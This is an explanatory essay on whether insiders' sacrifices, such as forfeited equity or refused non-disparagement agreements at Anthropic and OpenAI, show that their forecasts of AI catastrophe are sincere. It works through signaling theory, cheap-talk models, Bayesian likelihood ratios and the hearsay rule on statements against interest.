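# Costly signals and statements against interest as evidence that AI forecasts are sincere

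## What it means to pay for a forecast

Costly signals and statements against interest are evidence that a speaker believes what they say, because they gave something up to say it or stand to lose by having said it. In September 2026, people argued publicly about how much such evidence is worth in artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted a post in which he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Critics said it was one, or worked like one. In MyJoyOnline's *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley*, a republished BBC report, George Arison, who runs the dating app Grindr, acknowledged that Anthropic's people might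 mean it but called such talk "a great way to gin up more investor support". Richard Seymour made the charge more bluntly in the title of his opinion piece, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where Coxon had worked before, were both preparing to list their shares on the stock market.

### What counts as a forecast

A forecast in the strict sense has an event, a date by which the event is to happen, and a probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), gave all three in his reply to Coxon when he put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade". Coxon's sentence has an event and a date, but in place of a probability it has only the word "could", which fits one chance in a thousand as well as an even chance. Samuel Marks,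 another research lead at Anthropic, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" that might come "in the next few years", which makes the event and the date less precise as well.

Even Hubinger's version leaves much unspecified. "More than 10%" gives a minimum but no maximum. Anthony Ha, an editor at TechCrunch, took it for a subjective probability with no checkable calculation behind it, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch discussion. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reproduced a qualification that Hubinger added the next day. He thinks the risk from present models is low, and he worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that arises once AI systems start to build their own successors.

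Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something as bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Nolan calls the second figure close to Hubinger's, but the survey figure, as she gives it, has no deadline, and 10% within ten years is a much bolder claim than 10% at some point.

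Few listeners can check any of these numbers, so they judge the speaker instead. Axios, whose reporters had talked with dozens of people inside the companies and thought it reckless to ignore them, still described the warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise". Many of the speakers are paid by AI companies and own shares in them. Those shares rise when investors think the technology is powerful, and a machine that could end humanity would have to be very powerful. People who deny the danger have interests as well. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, and he told an audience of investors that Coxon's comments were untrue, according to people in the room who spoke to the BBC. A listener who discounts everyone with money at stake has hardly anyone left to listen to, so it is useful to know whose statements have cost them money.

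### The basic terms

*Cheap talk* is a statement that costs the speaker nothing whether or not it is true. For example, a man selling a used car might say that it runs beautifully. His claim may be true, but it doesn't help the buyer tell whether the car is good, because he would say the same of a wreck.

A *costly signal* is an act that is less costly or more worthwhile for someone who holds a belief than for someone who only claims to. Suppose a car seller includes a two-year guarantee on the engine. A seller who thinks the engine is sound expects to pay out less than one who knows it is failing, so the guarantee is evidence of what he believes. The word "costly" is a little misleading, because the amount a seller pays matters less than the difference between what honest and dishonest sellers expect to pay. If he spent the same money on fresh paint, the buyer would learn nothing about the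 engine, because a dishonest seller can buy paint just as easily.

A *statement against interest* harms the speaker's own money, position or legal standing. For example, a driver might tell the other party's insurer that she was looking at her phone when she hit the car. Most people would believe her, because she has no obvious reason to invent it. The phrase comes from the law of evidence. Courts normally refuse second-hand testimony, but they make an exception for some statements of this sort, on the reasoning that people seldom tell lies that harm themselves. This reasoning fails if the harm is only apparent, as when the driver admits to using her phone to hide that she had been drinking. An *offsetting gain* is whatever a speaker receives in exchange for a damaging statement. For a warning about AI, it might be attention, funding, a new job or a higher company valuation.

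A forecast is *sincere* if the speaker believes it and *accurate* if it matches what happens. A passenger who tears up a £600 ticket and leaves the airport because he is convinced his plane will crash is clearly sincere, but his forecast is inaccurate if the plane lands safely. The accuracy of a probability takes longer to judge, because a single outcome rarely settles whether "30%" was a good number. A weather forecaster is accurate, or well calibrated, if it rains on about three in ten of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain.

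The critics in September made different complaints, which the press tended to run together. Arison's suggestion about investor support was an attack on sincerity, and Huang's dismissal was an attack on accuracy. If Coxon really did give something up to speak, that answers Arison. It answers Huang only if people who make sacrifices for their forecasts also tend to be right, which needs separate evidence. Coxon's sentence makes the two complaints easy to confuse because, read literally, it is a report on his colleagues' beliefs, and it would be true even if they all believed in the danger and were all wrong.

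### How AI companies pay their staff

What a researcher can give up depends on how the company pays. Salaries for many roles at OpenAI typically start above $200,000, but employees usually receive more of their pay as *equity*, a share in the company. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Google's staff averaged about a sixth of that, adjusted for inflation, when Google went public in the early 2000s.

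Much of this equity takes the form of options. An option lets the holder buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option, so the holder gains any rise in the share price since then. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion shares in other forms. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, which made the average option worth about $80. People who joined early gained even more per option, since the options Anthropic granted through 2023 had an average price of 52 cents.

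*Vesting* is the schedule on which employees come to own their equity. American start-ups commonly spread it over four years and let nothing vest before a minimum period, called the cliff, which is often a year. Coxon described Anthropic's cliff as six months in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026); he left after four. Someone who leaves normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* gives the paper gain on all Anthropic employees' options at 30 September 2026 as $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. Employees could collect the remaining $46 billion or so only by staying.

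The same article shows how a headline figure for staff wealth can mislead. Dividing the employees' combined stake by the headcount gives about $44 million each. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that around 5,100 of some 5,300 employees held equity worth more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million. Sacra counted only vested equity, which probably explains part of the gap. Both estimates come from models, because the filing does not disclose individual holdings. How much a particular person gave up depends on that person's own grant and dates.

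Even vested shares can be hard to turn into cash. A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, and the company can usually block a sale. Staff therefore wait for the company to arrange a tender offer, in which outside investors buy a limited number of employees' shares, or sell through a marketplace such as Hill if the company lets them. A listing makes selling easier, but often not immediately. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders of Anthropic shares must wait up to 180 days, and the co-founders and largest holders up to 365, but that employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. The price can change while holders wait. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17.

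Whether a former employee still owns shares matters when judging his warning. One who holds vested shares that he cannot yet sell loses money if his warning lowers the share price and gains if it raises the price, while one who has sold all his shares is not financially affected by the change.

Company heads are in a different financial position from their staff, and from one another. Fore reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned no equity in the company and drew a salary of $76,001 in 2024, but was a multibillionaire through his other investments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owns a large stake in his company, and he and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reported that he was on track to become one of the richest people in the world once Anthropic went public.

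The last piece of the arrangement is the *exit agreement*, a contract that a company asks a departing employee to sign. It may include a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise the company in return for something, commonly severance pay. A harsher version makes the employee's vested shares, or permission to sell them, depend on signing, which is a strong threat when the company already controls who may sell. An employee who refuses to sign so that he can speak freely can then lose equity he had already earned, which is a heavier loss than missing a vesting date. Some agreements also forbid signers to mention that the agreement exists, so an outsider cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because he is content or because he signed.

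### Three kinds of case

Nearly all the costly statements about AI belong to one of three kinds. They differ in what the speaker puts at risk.

- *Equity given up.* The speaker leaves, or refuses to sign an exit agreement, at the price of shares that he would otherwise have had, as Coxon did when he left two months before his first Anthropic shares were due.
- *Resignation.* The speaker gives up the post and its future pay but keeps whatever has vested, and uses the departure to issue a warning, as the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma did in February 2026 when he left Anthropic to write and study poetry and declared that the "world is in peril".
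- *A company head's warning.* The speaker stays in charge of the company and describes its products as dangerous, as Amodei did in the essay of September 2026 in which he called for slower development and global regulation.

Coxon belongs under two of these headings, but Hubinger and Marks fit none of them well. They repeated the substance of his warning under their own names and kept their jobs, and it is unclear what, if anything, they lost by posting.

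### Questions to ask

Seven questions apply to these statements, though the fourth is only for company heads. They are in this order because there is little point in asking whether a sacrifice correlates with the truth before establishing that someone made one.

1. How much more likely is this act from someone who believes the forecast than from someone who doesn't? If a disbeliever would have done the same thing almost as readily, the cost proves little, however large it was.
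2. What did the person lose, once one has subtracted what they kept? Shares from a previous employer count, and so does the next job.
3. Was the departure about the forecast at all, and what did it bring? People leave for several reasons at once, and a warning can be the most presentable of them.
4. If the speaker runs a company, does the warning hurt that company or help it?
5. Who else was in a position to speak, and why did they stay silent or say the opposite? One resignation from a staff of thousands means something different if the others privately agree.
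6. How much of the listener's reaction comes from the sacrifice itself? Someone who has given up a fortune is moving to listen to, and he would be just as moving if he were mistaken.
7. Do people who pay for their forecasts turn out to be right more often than people who don't?

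## How much a cost can prove

A researcher who gives up shares to issue a warning is in much the same position as a job applicant who has spent years and a lot of money on a degree. In both cases, an observer who can't read the person's mind wants to know what the expense shows. *Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), answers this question for the applicant with a small numerical example that also applies to warnings about AI.

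### Spence's job applicants

In Spence's model, an employer can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. A Group I worker produces 1 unit of value for the employer and a Group II worker produces 2. Applicants can buy any amount of education, and the employer sees how much each has bought. Education adds nothing to productivity in this example, which is unrealistic but means that the employer can gain only information from seeing a degree. A unit of education costs a Group I worker 1 and a Group II worker 0.5. These costs include time and mental effort as well as fees, so Group II workers may simply find studying less painful.

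Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least T units of education belongs to Group II. He pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Nobody buys more than T, because the extra earns nothing, and for the same reason nobody buys an amount between zero and T. Each applicant therefore compares two options:

- A Group I worker gets 1 with no education and 2 − T with it, so he stays uneducated if T is more than 1.
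- A Group II worker gets 1 with no education and 2 − T/2 with it, so she buys the education if T is less than 2.

For any T between 1 and 2, only Group II workers choose education, so the employer's belief proves correct. At T = 1.5, for example, education would leave a Group I worker with 0.5 and a Group II worker with 1.25, while either would get 1 without it.

Spence's critical assumption is that a signal costs less for the people whose quality it is supposed to reveal. If a unit of education cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence adds that a difference in cost isn't always enough. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, neither would separate the groups, because one unit would cost little enough for Group I workers to get it too, and three would cost a Group II worker 1.5 for a gain of 1.

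A higher cost doesn't improve the sorting. The employer sorts applicants perfectly whether T is 1.1 or 1.9, and the higher figure only makes Group II workers spend more. Education can also reveal nothing because everyone buys it. Suppose that half of the applicants belong to each group, and that the employer treats people with 0.4 units as a mix of both groups, worth 1.5 on average, and people with less as Group I. A Group I worker then ends up with 1.1 if he buys the education and 1 if he doesn't, so he buys it. Group II workers buy it too, so the employer learns nothing about which group an applicant belongs to.

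The model applies to a warning about AI if belief in the forecast takes the place of productivity and giving up shares takes the place of education. Giving up the shares is then a signal only if it costs a believer less than a non-believer. Money is worth less to someone who expects to die soon, but this effect is small at the probabilities people state. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% should value the shares about a tenth less than a colleague who puts it at zero, if they agree about everything else. They probably disagree about other things too, because a person who thinks AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone may also think that it will earn a great deal of money first. In that case, the believer gives up more by leaving.

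The more important difference is probably the cost of staying. An employee who thinks his work is helping to cause a disaster finds it distressing to stay, and Spence counts psychic costs alongside financial ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee who resigns publicly gives up shares worth £2 million. Anyone who resigns gains attention and job offers worth £500,000, and a believer also gains relief worth £2 million. The believer leaves and the non-believer stays, so resigning is evidence of belief. If the attention and offers are worth £3 million, both leave, and giving up the shares is no evidence of belief. If they are worth £500,000 but the relief is worth only £1 million, both stay, and an observer can't tell them apart.

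The comparison with Spence's job applicants fails in one respect that makes warnings harder to interpret. An employer in Spence's model eventually finds out how productive new workers are and corrects any mistake in how he reads degrees. People who hear a warning in 2026 about 2030 get no such feedback, and they may never learn whether the speaker believed it. They can be wrong for years about what kind of person gives up shares.

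Spence also limits his model to people who signal rarely and therefore have no reputation for reliability to protect. The model fits a researcher who resigns once, but it fits a company head less well, because he will make many public statements and can lose credibility if the early ones turn out to be false.

### What free statements can still convey

Most forecasts about AI cost the speaker little or nothing, but some are still worth attention. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and can say anything at no cost. In their model, the adviser reports only a range in which the truth lies, and, under certain assumptions, her reports are more informative the more closely her preferences match the decision-maker's.

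A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple case. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The decision-maker wants to take an action that matches the number, while the adviser wants an action that is higher by a fixed amount, b. The decision-maker knows about this difference. If he believed the adviser always reported the exact number, she would do better by adding b to it before reporting. He can foresee this, so he can't take exact reports at face value.

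A vaguer message can still be credible. The adviser says "low" if the number is below some cut-off and "high" if it is above, and the decision-maker chooses the middle of the range she has named. This works only if an adviser whose number is exactly at the cut-off finds the two actions equally good, which puts the cut-off at 1/2 − 2b. If b is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, "low" leads to an action of 0.15, and "high" leads to 0.65. An adviser who sees that the true number is 0.2 would like an action of 0.3. Saying "high" would produce 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so she does better by truthfully saying "low".

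As b shrinks, the adviser can credibly use more levels. The same reasoning allows three once b falls below one-twelfth, and she can report the exact number if b is zero. Once b reaches a quarter, nothing she says carries any information. There is also always an equilibrium in which the adviser says the same thing whatever the truth is and the decision-maker ignores her, so partly shared interests make communication possible without guaranteeing it. (Nearly forty years later, Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one; the theorem itself was right.)

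Suppose an AI researcher wants the public to be safe but would like it to be somewhat more cautious than it would choose to be if it knew everything she knows. With costless statements, she can still credibly tell listeners whether she thinks the danger is serious or negligible, but not whether she thinks it is 10% or 15%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" may therefore be about as precise as a costless statement can usefully be. The model also requires listeners to know how far the speaker's aims differ from their own, and people disagree about this in AI. If Arison is right that the talk serves to attract investors, the difference is large and the words alone are almost no evidence of what the speaker believes.

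Real speech usually has some cost to the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models in which people can withhold information but can't lie, and models that follow Crawford and Sobel, in which lying costs nothing. An employee who signs a false claim about her own field is somewhere between the two, because she can lie, but her colleagues will know and some will disapprove.

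### Working out the likelihood ratio

Real people behave less uniformly than Spence's two groups. Some believers will keep their shares and some non-believers will give theirs up, so giving up shares makes belief more probable without proving it. How much more probable depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false.

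Suppose an insider says that a certain disaster is likely, and a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that he believes it. The listener also estimates that 10% of insiders who believed it would give up their shares over it, and that 1% of those who didn't believe it would give up theirs for some other reason. Out of 1,000 such insiders, 50 of the 500 believers and 5 of the 500 non-believers would give up their shares. If the listener then learns that this insider gave up his shares, the chance that he is a believer is 50 out of 55, or 91%. The likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 1%, which is 10.

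Suppose instead that resigning publicly has become a good way to get a book contract or a well-funded post, so that 5% of non-believers would do it. Then 50 believers still resign, but so do 25 non-believers. The chance that the insider is sincere is now 50 out of 75, or 67%, and the ratio is 2, even though he has given up as many shares as before.

A higher cost is stronger evidence only when it deters non-believers more than it deters believers. If the shares were worth ten times as much, perhaps only 1% of believers would give them up, along with 0.1% of non-believers. Both rates have fallen by the same factor, so the ratio is still 10 and the listener still ends at 91%. A very high cost can even weaken the evidence, if the few people who can afford it are already rich and would hardly notice the loss.

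Someone who dismisses a resignation as marketing can accept that the speaker lost money and still claim that many people would have done the same without believing the forecast. That claim is about the 1% or the 5%, and nobody has measured those rates for AI researchers. Reasonable listeners who guess different rates can therefore draw different conclusions from the same sacrifice.

### From the belief to the event

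The listener has now learned something about what the speaker believes. To judge whether the disaster will happen, she also has to decide how much weight to give an insider's belief. Continuing the invented example, suppose she thinks the disaster has a 14% chance of happening if the insider believes his forecast and a 6% chance if he doesn't. Before she hears of any payment, she thinks he is equally likely to believe it or not, so she gives the disaster a 10% chance.

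Learning of the payment raises her confidence in his sincerity to 91%. Her probability for the event becomes 91% of 14% plus 9% of 6%, or about 13%. The payment has made her nearly certain that he is sincere, but has raised her probability for the event by only about three percentage points. A larger sacrifice could not raise it much further. Even if he gave up everything he owned and she became completely sure that he meant it, her probability would be 14%, because that is the probability she gives the event if he is sincere.

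The starting point makes a difference too. The table gives the same calculation for three listeners who begin with different opinions of the speaker.

| Chance that he is sincere, before the payment | Chance of the event, before | After a payment with a ratio of 2 | After a payment with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | sincere 18%, event 7.5% | sincere 53%, event 10.2% |
| 50% | 10% | sincere 67%, event 11.3% | sincere 91%, event 13.3% |
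| 90% | 13.2% | sincere 95%, event 13.6% | sincere 99%, event 13.9% |

A listener who already trusts the speaker learns almost nothing from the payment. A sceptic changes her mind the most, but even she ends up seeing only about a 10% chance that the speaker is sincere.

The payment moves the listener's estimate only slightly because it is strong evidence that the insider believes his forecast, but his belief is weak evidence that the disaster is coming. Her figures imply that he would hold this belief 70% of the time if the disaster were coming and 48% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of only about 1.5. Although the payment is ten times as likely from a believer as from a non-believer, it is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. A listener who thinks insiders are much better informed than this will put the probability of disaster, given a sincere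 insider, well above 14%, and will be right to move further. She needs evidence other than the payment to justify this, such as insiders' access to unreleased systems or their record on earlier forecasts.

The calculation assumes that once the listener knows someone believes the forecast, learning that he also gave up his shares does not change her estimate of how likely the disaster is. This may be false, because most believers might rely on general arguments, while the few who give up their shares are mostly people who have seen an alarming test result. If the disaster has a 30% chance given a believer who gave up his shares, learning that he did so raises the listener's estimate from 10% to about 28%, well past the supposed ceiling.

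A sacrifice can also be evidence against a forecast. The believers who make it might be the most impulsive, or might live among friends who all share the same fear, and their judgement might be worse than that of the believers who don't. If the event has only an 8% chance given that a believer made the sacrifice, the listener should lower her estimate from 10% to about 8% when she learns of it, even though she is now almost certain that he is sincere.

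It can also fail in two less dramatic ways. The example treats belief as something a person either has or lacks, but a payment might also distinguish a strong belief from a mild one. And a resignation can change the event itself, either by prompting a government to act or by removing a careful person from the company. Only evidence about how forecasts by people who paid have turned out can show which of these effects matters. Unlike the stake in a bet, shares that someone gives up are gone whether or not the disaster comes.

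### The law's version

English judges were already dealing with the same problem by 1808, long before economists were. Courts normally refuse second-hand testimony, which lawyers call hearsay. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the person may have lied, seen wrongly or remembered badly, or the listener may have misunderstood, and there is no oath or cross-examination to expose the problem. In US federal courts, Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for statements against interest when the speaker isn't available to testify. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true".

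In Williamson, a deputy sheriff stopped a rental car that was weaving on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot. The driver, Reginald Harris, told a federal drug agent that he was transporting it for Fredel Williamson. He also described a Cuban supplier and a dumpster where he was to leave the drugs, but later admitted that he had made up both. At Williamson's trial, Harris refused to testify despite a grant of immunity and a court order. The judge let the agent repeat what Harris had said because Harris had incriminated himself by saying it, and the jury convicted Williamson.

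The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that the rule covers only the individual remarks that damage the speaker, not everything he says in the same conversation. She pointed out that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie, and that a truth which incriminates the liar is especially persuasive. In a part of the opinion that lacked a majority, she applied this to Harris. By admitting that he knew about the cocaine, he gave up his only real defence, so that remark was against his interest. Naming Williamson did him very little harm, and he may have hoped to shorten his sentence by helping the police catch a more important criminal.

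The same separation is useful for warnings about AI. A former employee might say, "I signed off a safety test that I knew was inadequate, and this technology will kill millions of people by 2030." The admission could end her career or bring a lawsuit, so there is good reason to believe it. The prediction adds no further risk for her, so although it may be true, the admission doesn't support it.

John Wigmore, who wrote a standard treatise on evidence, thought that courts should accept every fact in a statement against interest, not only the damaging ones, because the circumstances indicated the speaker's "sincerity and accuracy". Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for himself and two colleagues, would have admitted related remarks that were neutral and excluded those that served the speaker. He thought the majority's approach, which admitted only the self-incriminating remarks, gave absurd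 results. If a man confessed, "I robbed the store alone," another person on trial for the same robbery could use the words "I robbed the store" but not "alone", the word that cleared him.

The rule assumes that people seldom tell lies that harm themselves. O'Connor called this common sense and thought it held even for fairly dishonest people, as long as they were reasonable. Critics mainly object that the statement may do the speaker less harm than it seems to, or that the speaker may be getting something for it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues thought that none of Harris's statements qualified. The police had caught him with the drugs and a denial was unlikely to save him, so confessing did him almost no further harm. Similarly, an AI company employee who was about to be dismissed anyway loses little by speaking out. Kennedy accepted that someone might confess to get lenient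 treatment or to clear his conscience. *Do Statements Against Interest Exist?* (Cronan, 2002) criticises the rule's reliability in general and proposes a new version.

Courts have responded partly by asking for more evidence. In criminal cases the federal rule requires other circumstances that clearly indicate the statement is trustworthy. A recent amendment requires judges to consider any independent evidence for or against the statement, along with its timing, its spontaneity and the speaker's likely motives. The committee's note gives the example of evidence that a man who confessed had been near the scene of the crime. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Colorado Rules of Evidence* (2025) adopted the same requirement, but a report from the New Jersey Courts describes a state rule that doesn't require corroboration. A draft note to an earlier proposed amendment, also headed *Federal Rules of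 Evidence*, warned judges that once they have admitted a statement because it hurts the speaker, they can't cite that harm again as a separate sign that it is reliable. Readers of AI warnings can easily make the same mistake by treating a speaker's decision to give up a fortune first as proof that he is sincere and then as a further reason to think him right.

Courts can usually treat a sincere confession as true because people confess to things they know directly. Harris knew whether there was cocaine in his suitcase, so if he believed there was, there almost certainly was. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about 2030. An insider may know directly what a model did in a test last month or what a manager said in a meeting, and a costly statement about those things deserves nearly as much trust as a confession. But an insider who predicts what AI will do to the world is making an inference,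 and can be completely sincere and still have reasoned badly.

### Belief, conscience or anger

So far the example has grouped together everyone who gives up shares without believing the forecast, but their motives can be quite different, and several are honourable. Spence noted that the same qualification can be informative for some jobs and useless for others, because its cost can be lower for people with one kind of ability and unrelated to another kind. Similarly, giving up shares may be good evidence of something other than belief in the forecast.

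A sacrifice may be evidence of moral conviction. In an invented example, a researcher named Anna thinks there is a 2% chance that her company's work will lead to a catastrophe. She resigns and loses her shares because she thinks nobody has the right to impose such a risk on strangers. Another researcher, Ben, thinks the chance is 20%, but he stays because he thinks he can reduce it by doing so. A listener who infers their estimates from the size of their sacrifices will wrongly conclude that Anna is more pessimistic. Hubinger is in something like Ben's position, since he gives a figure above 10% and still works at Anthropic. Anna's sacrifice shows that she takes her moral view seriously, but it is little evidence of whether the right number is 2% or 20%. A listener who wants to know that has to ask her for her number and her reasons.

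Giving up money to leave a company may also be evidence of anger. An employee whose project was cancelled, or who has fallen out with his manager, may be willing to lose money to get away and to damage the company. A public warning about extinction also looks better than a complaint about a manager. He need not be lying, because people who are angry with their employer find it easier to believe the worst of its products. But an angry employee might give up the same money whether or not he strongly believed the forecast, in which case the sacrifice has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of that belief.

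A listener can sometimes tell these motives apart by looking at the person's other actions. If someone leaves one AI company, citing the danger, and then takes a similar job at a competitor, anger or ambition explains the move much better than belief in the forecast. If they turn down all such work, the sacrifice fits both belief in the forecast and moral conviction, and can't show which one motivated them.

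## Adding up what a departing researcher gave up

Whether a non-believer would have refused to make a sacrifice depends on how large it seemed at the time. News reports rarely give this figure. They tend to give the value of everything the person held or hoped to hold, which can be many times what they stood to lose by speaking.

Suppose a newspaper reports that an engineer named Clara "walked away from $3 million" to criticise her employer. She owned $2 million of vested shares, and staying for two more years would have brought her another $1 million. When she resigned, the company asked her to promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel $500,000 of her vested shares if she refused. She refused anyway. She also had $2 million in savings. The account of her refusal has six entries:

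- *The amount at stake:* $500,000, because the company threatened no more than that.
- *Its share of her wealth:* one-eighth of the $4 million she owned.
- *The chance of loss as she saw it:* 40%, which makes her expected loss $200,000.
- *What she finally lost:* nothing, because the company backed down.
- *What she kept:* all $4 million. She would have kept $3.5 million even if the company had carried out its threat.
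- *What anyone leaving would have lost anyway:* the $1 million of unvested shares. A colleague who resigned to open a vineyard would have lost the same.

Clara therefore expected her refusal to cost her $200,000, a fifteenth of the amount in the headline. The $1 million is a separate cost of her resignation. It counts as a cost of her beliefs only if she would have stayed without them, and even then she will probably recover some of it, because another employer will pay her for the same two years.

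### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Until May 2024, the threat at OpenAI covered all of a departing employee's vested equity. The company paid its staff partly in profit participation units, a form of equity they could sell only in tender offers OpenAI arranged. Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, puts the usual package at a $300,000 base salary and about $500,000 a year in units.

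New employees agreed when they joined to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their equity units, including vested ones. People usually understand a general release as a mutual promise not to sue, but the document OpenAI gave departing employees went much further. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (quoted on Simon Willison's blog) that it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Employees who signed and later broke the agreement could also lose their equity.

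Piper's follow-up story, excerpted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, described exit documents that expired after seven days. Most former employees signed them. When some objected to the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from tender offers instead.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whose comment to Vox Business Insider repeated, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

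### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Kokotajlo's statement from June 2024. Kokotajlo wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made it clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign the paperwork. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and left without signing.

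TIME put Kokotajlo's equity at about $2 million. Two years of the usual grants would have come to about $1 million, so either his units had risen in value or his grants were larger than usual. The units had no market price, and Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value them.

He was more definite about their share of his wealth. On LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post, the user simeon_c suggested that charitable funders should make up part of his loss and asked how much it was. Kokotajlo answered that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, and later explained that for every $85 he gave up, the family had $15 left. At that ratio, if TIME's figure is right, they had about $350,000 left.

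One reader in the same discussion assumed that Kokotajlo meant unvested equity, as he would have at most start-ups. In that case, refusing to sign would have cost him nothing, since he would have lost the equity by resigning anyway. The reader later posted a correction after learning that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal" and tied vested equity to signing. By resigning, Kokotajlo also lost his unvested units and a job that paid, on the usual terms, about $800,000 a year, but a colleague who left quietly and signed everything would have lost those too.

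On 18 May 2024, a day after Piper's first report, Sam Altman confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never "clawed back anyone's vested equity", that it would not do so to people who refused to sign, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide power over employees' equity. Within days OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

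Altman's statement may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the threat was empty, because a company that gets nearly everyone to sign has almost nobody to take equity from. Kokotajlo's 60 days had not yet run out when Altman spoke, so nobody knows what OpenAI would have done with his units if the press had taken no interest.

Kokotajlo appears to have kept his units. OpenAI's promise not to cancel units covered people who had refused to sign, and he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that the episode had "ended up working out better than I expected". But OpenAI still controlled the tender offers, so he may have had to wait some time before he could sell his units.

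Other people's summaries of the case often leave out how it ended. In May 2024, thezvi wrote in *OpenAI* that Kokotajlo "gave up his equity", which was fair at the time. A year later, according to one transcript, the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours introduced him as someone who had risked giving up millions of dollars. In another transcript of the same episode, his refusal "meant giving up" the millions.

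### Why a loss that never came still counts

Kokotajlo's refusal is stronger evidence of sincerity the more seriously he took the threatened loss when he decided, whether or not the threat was carried out. Similarly, a witness who testifies after a gang has threatened to burn down his shop shows that he is determined to speak if he believed the threat, even if the gang never acts on it.

Suppose that an OpenAI employee with no particular fears about AI is leaving with $2 million in vested units, and that freedom to criticise the company is worth $100,000 to him. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI will cancel the units if he refuses to sign, refusing has an expected cost of $1 million, so he signs. If he puts the chance at 2%, the expected cost is $40,000, so he refuses. A refusal therefore helps to distinguish a worried researcher from this man only if the threat looks real at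 the time, whether or not OpenAI later carries it out.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, told Kokotajlo that the threat looked in hindsight like "an obvious bluff", but Kokotajlo said that in 2024 he had been "so afraid", particularly of breaking the law by accident. He said he didn't know the law and thought such agreements might be normal. He and his wife had talked to friends and taken legal advice. He expected a small news story and some indignation from people already worried about AI safety, and he didn't foresee that OpenAI's own staff would take his side.

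His account deserves some caution, because people remember their fears selectively and he told it a year later, in a version that reflects well on him. His LessWrong comment is better evidence because he wrote it before OpenAI backed down. In it he referred to "the equity I gave up", as though he had already lost it.

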